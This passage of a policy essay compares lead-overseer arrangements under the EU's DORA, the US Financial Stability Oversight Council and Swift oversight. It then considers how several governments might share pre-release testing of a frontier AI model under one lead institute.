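Suppose a cloud company runs payment software for hundreds of European banks. The banks list their technology contracts in registers, which national authorities pass to the three agencies. The agencies consider how much damage a failure would do and how easily customers could switch. They tell the company that it appears to be critical, and it has six weeks to respond. If they then designate it as critical, the agency whose sector has the most assets among the company's financial customers becomes its lead overseer. Here that would be the banking authority.

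The lead writes a yearly plan for the company. It coordinates with the other two agencies through a **Joint Oversight Network**, so that the three treat similar companies alike. A **joint examination team**, with staff from the agencies and from national authorities, inspects the company. If the team found, for example, that the company's main and backup systems relied on the same internal software, so that one fault could stop both, the lead would consult the **Oversight Forum**, in which every member state has a representative, and issue recommendations within three months of finishing the inspection.

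The company then has 60 days to agree to follow them or explain why it won't. If its explanation is inadequate, the lead can say so publicly. National authorities warn the banks of the risk and check what they do about it. As a last resort, the authorities can order a bank to suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

On 18 November 2025 the agencies designated the first 19 companies. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, Bloomberg and several telecoms and consulting companies. The designations made examinations possible in 2026. Recommendations go to the companies and the authorities, not to the public, so outsiders have little evidence yet of whether the system makes cloud services safer.

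### Recommendations that do not bind

The lead overseer can penalise a company for obstructing an examination, but not for ignoring the result. If a company withholds information or refuses an inspection, the lead can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in yearly revenue, that is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. The lead cannot impose this penalty on a company that declines to separate the backup from the main system.

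The authorities can press the cloud company on that point only through its customers. A bank may need a year or more to move its payment software to another provider, and a sudden suspension could hurt the bank more than the cloud company. National authorities may also disagree. If the French authority ordered its banks to stop using the service and the Irish one did not, the company would have an incentive to wait and see who joined the French. The lead can then send the authorities an opinion on what to do, but that is also non-binding. In Britain, by contrast, a 2023 law lets the financial regulators give binding directions to the technology suppliers that the Treasury designates.

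Under DORA, once the lead has notified a company of its yearly plan, national authorities may take measures against that company only with the lead's agreement. This protects the company from 27 conflicting demands, but it restricts authorities more than Responsibility E, which leaves every participant free to act.

The structure is also complicated. In 2021, while lawmakers were still debating DORA, the three agencies asked for one joint executive body to run the oversight. They didn't get it, but in 2024 they appointed a single director for a joint team. If several leads shared the oversight of AI, they would probably also want a common staff.

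### A chair without control

The American Financial Stability Oversight Council has a chair, but nobody conducts oversight on behalf of the whole group. Congress created the council in 2010, after the financial crisis. The treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and other financial regulators. Each of these regulators has its own law, staff and budget. The council can recommend stricter rules to one of them, which must adopt the rules or explain its refusal.

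Money market funds were a test of this power. Savers treat these funds almost like bank accounts, and in 2008 many withdrew their money at once. In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a reform because most of her fellow commissioners would not support it. The council revived the stalled effort by publishing proposed recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted its own reform in 2014. But the new rules allowed funds to restrict withdrawals when they ran short of cash, and in March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw before funds could do so. The Federal Reserve had to step in again, and the SEC removed that provision in 2023.

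The council's one strong power is to place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It used this power on four companies in 2013 and 2014. General Electric's finance arm sold most of its business and was released from that supervision, which suggests the power had some effect. The insurer MetLife won its challenge in court in 2016, and the council released the last of the four in 2018.

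The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2016 that the council might lack the tools to deal with risks across the financial system. It suggested that Congress consider matching the council's powers to its mission. The National Bank of Belgium also had few powers before 2026, but every day it had a team inside the company it oversaw. All the overseers saw the same evidence about that one company, whereas the council's members each see mainly their own part of the market.

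### One AI model, several governments

Suppose Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the EU want a new American model tested before its release, and choose Britain's AI Security Institute as lead. Unlike in the institutes' joint exercises, the group would advise governments on a particular product. Its members could divide the four decisions that any oversight body faces as follows.

| Decision | What the lead would do | What the other governments would keep |
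|---|---|---|
| What to test | Write one plan after consulting them | The right to add tests, such as ones in their own languages |
| Access | Negotiate with the developer once and keep the records | Places on the testing team, and the evidence behind each finding |
| Publication | Issue a common report | The right to publish a disagreement |
| Repairs | Send recommendations and check the results | The power to restrict the model at home |

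Letting the other four institutes add their own tests costs money, but it maintains some testing skill outside the lead institute. If those four stopped testing altogether, a mistake by the British institute would mislead all five governments.

Suppose the common report clears the model, and criminals soon use it to attack hospitals by giving it instructions in Japanese. Japan had asked for tests in Japanese, but the British institute had dropped them to meet the release date. Its director would have to explain that choice to the British Parliament. But Japan's parliament can't summon a British official, so by Bovens's test the lead would be accountable only at home. Japanese politicians could question their own institute, which knew about the missing tests and could still have advised against using the model. The founding agreement could make the lead more accountable abroad by requiring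 it to give every member a written account of any missed danger, which each member could present to its own parliament.

The developer would also have to remain accountable. Swift states that it remains responsible for its own security and that oversight does not certify it. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, or the developer could advertise the oversight report as government approval.

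Choosing the lead would be contentious. Under Responsibility E's presumption, the lead would be the home authority. For most leading developers outside China, that is the American testing centre, which has a small budget and uncertain independence. DORA's rule, which is based on who depends on the service, would favour governments with many users and would probably produce a lead with no legal power over the developer's headquarters.

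### Where the comparison fails

Swift changes slowly, so its overseers could go 20 years between major reviews of their arrangement, and a month of consultation about a new rule does little harm. At a leading AI developer, a month is about half the usual gap between models. The lead overseer would therefore need permission to issue provisional findings within days, and the other governments would have to decide beforehand how to respond to them.

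Central banks can also share most of what they learn because none of them wants to exploit a weakness in Swift. But if AI testing revealed a new ability to break into computer networks, the lead's own intelligence service might want to use it before anyone else heard of it. Secrecy has caused trouble even among the G10 central banks. In 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been obtaining Swift's records to trace terrorists' money, which the overseers had known since 2002. Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, told the European Parliament that they had considered the matter outside their role and that secrecy rules had prevented them from passing it on. An AI agreement would have to list the findings that the lead must share, and the other members could not easily tell whether it had done so.

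Rival states would find it harder to work under one lead. Swift's page on its oversight lists the central banks of China, India and Russia as members of the wider forum. They had a reason to take part because their banks used the network and wanted it to work. That shared interest did not protect Russia in March 2022, when the EU made Swift disconnect seven Russian banks after the invasion of Ukraine. China would be unwise to assume that an American or British lead would treat a Chinese model neutrally, and the United States and Britain would be equally unwise to expect neutrality from a Chinese lead. Rivals could still copy the crisis calls of the CLS overseers, which require only agreed contacts and a promise to warn one another.

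Swift can't easily leave Belgium, and a large cloud company would not willingly give up Europe's banks as customers. An AI developer can refuse oversight more easily. Meta kept some of its models out of the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and a developer can also keep its most capable model for internal use. A foreign lead then has little to threaten the developer with, since it can't restrict a product that isn't on sale. It would need help from the developer's own government, which can also obstruct it, as the American government obstructed the British institute until October 2026.
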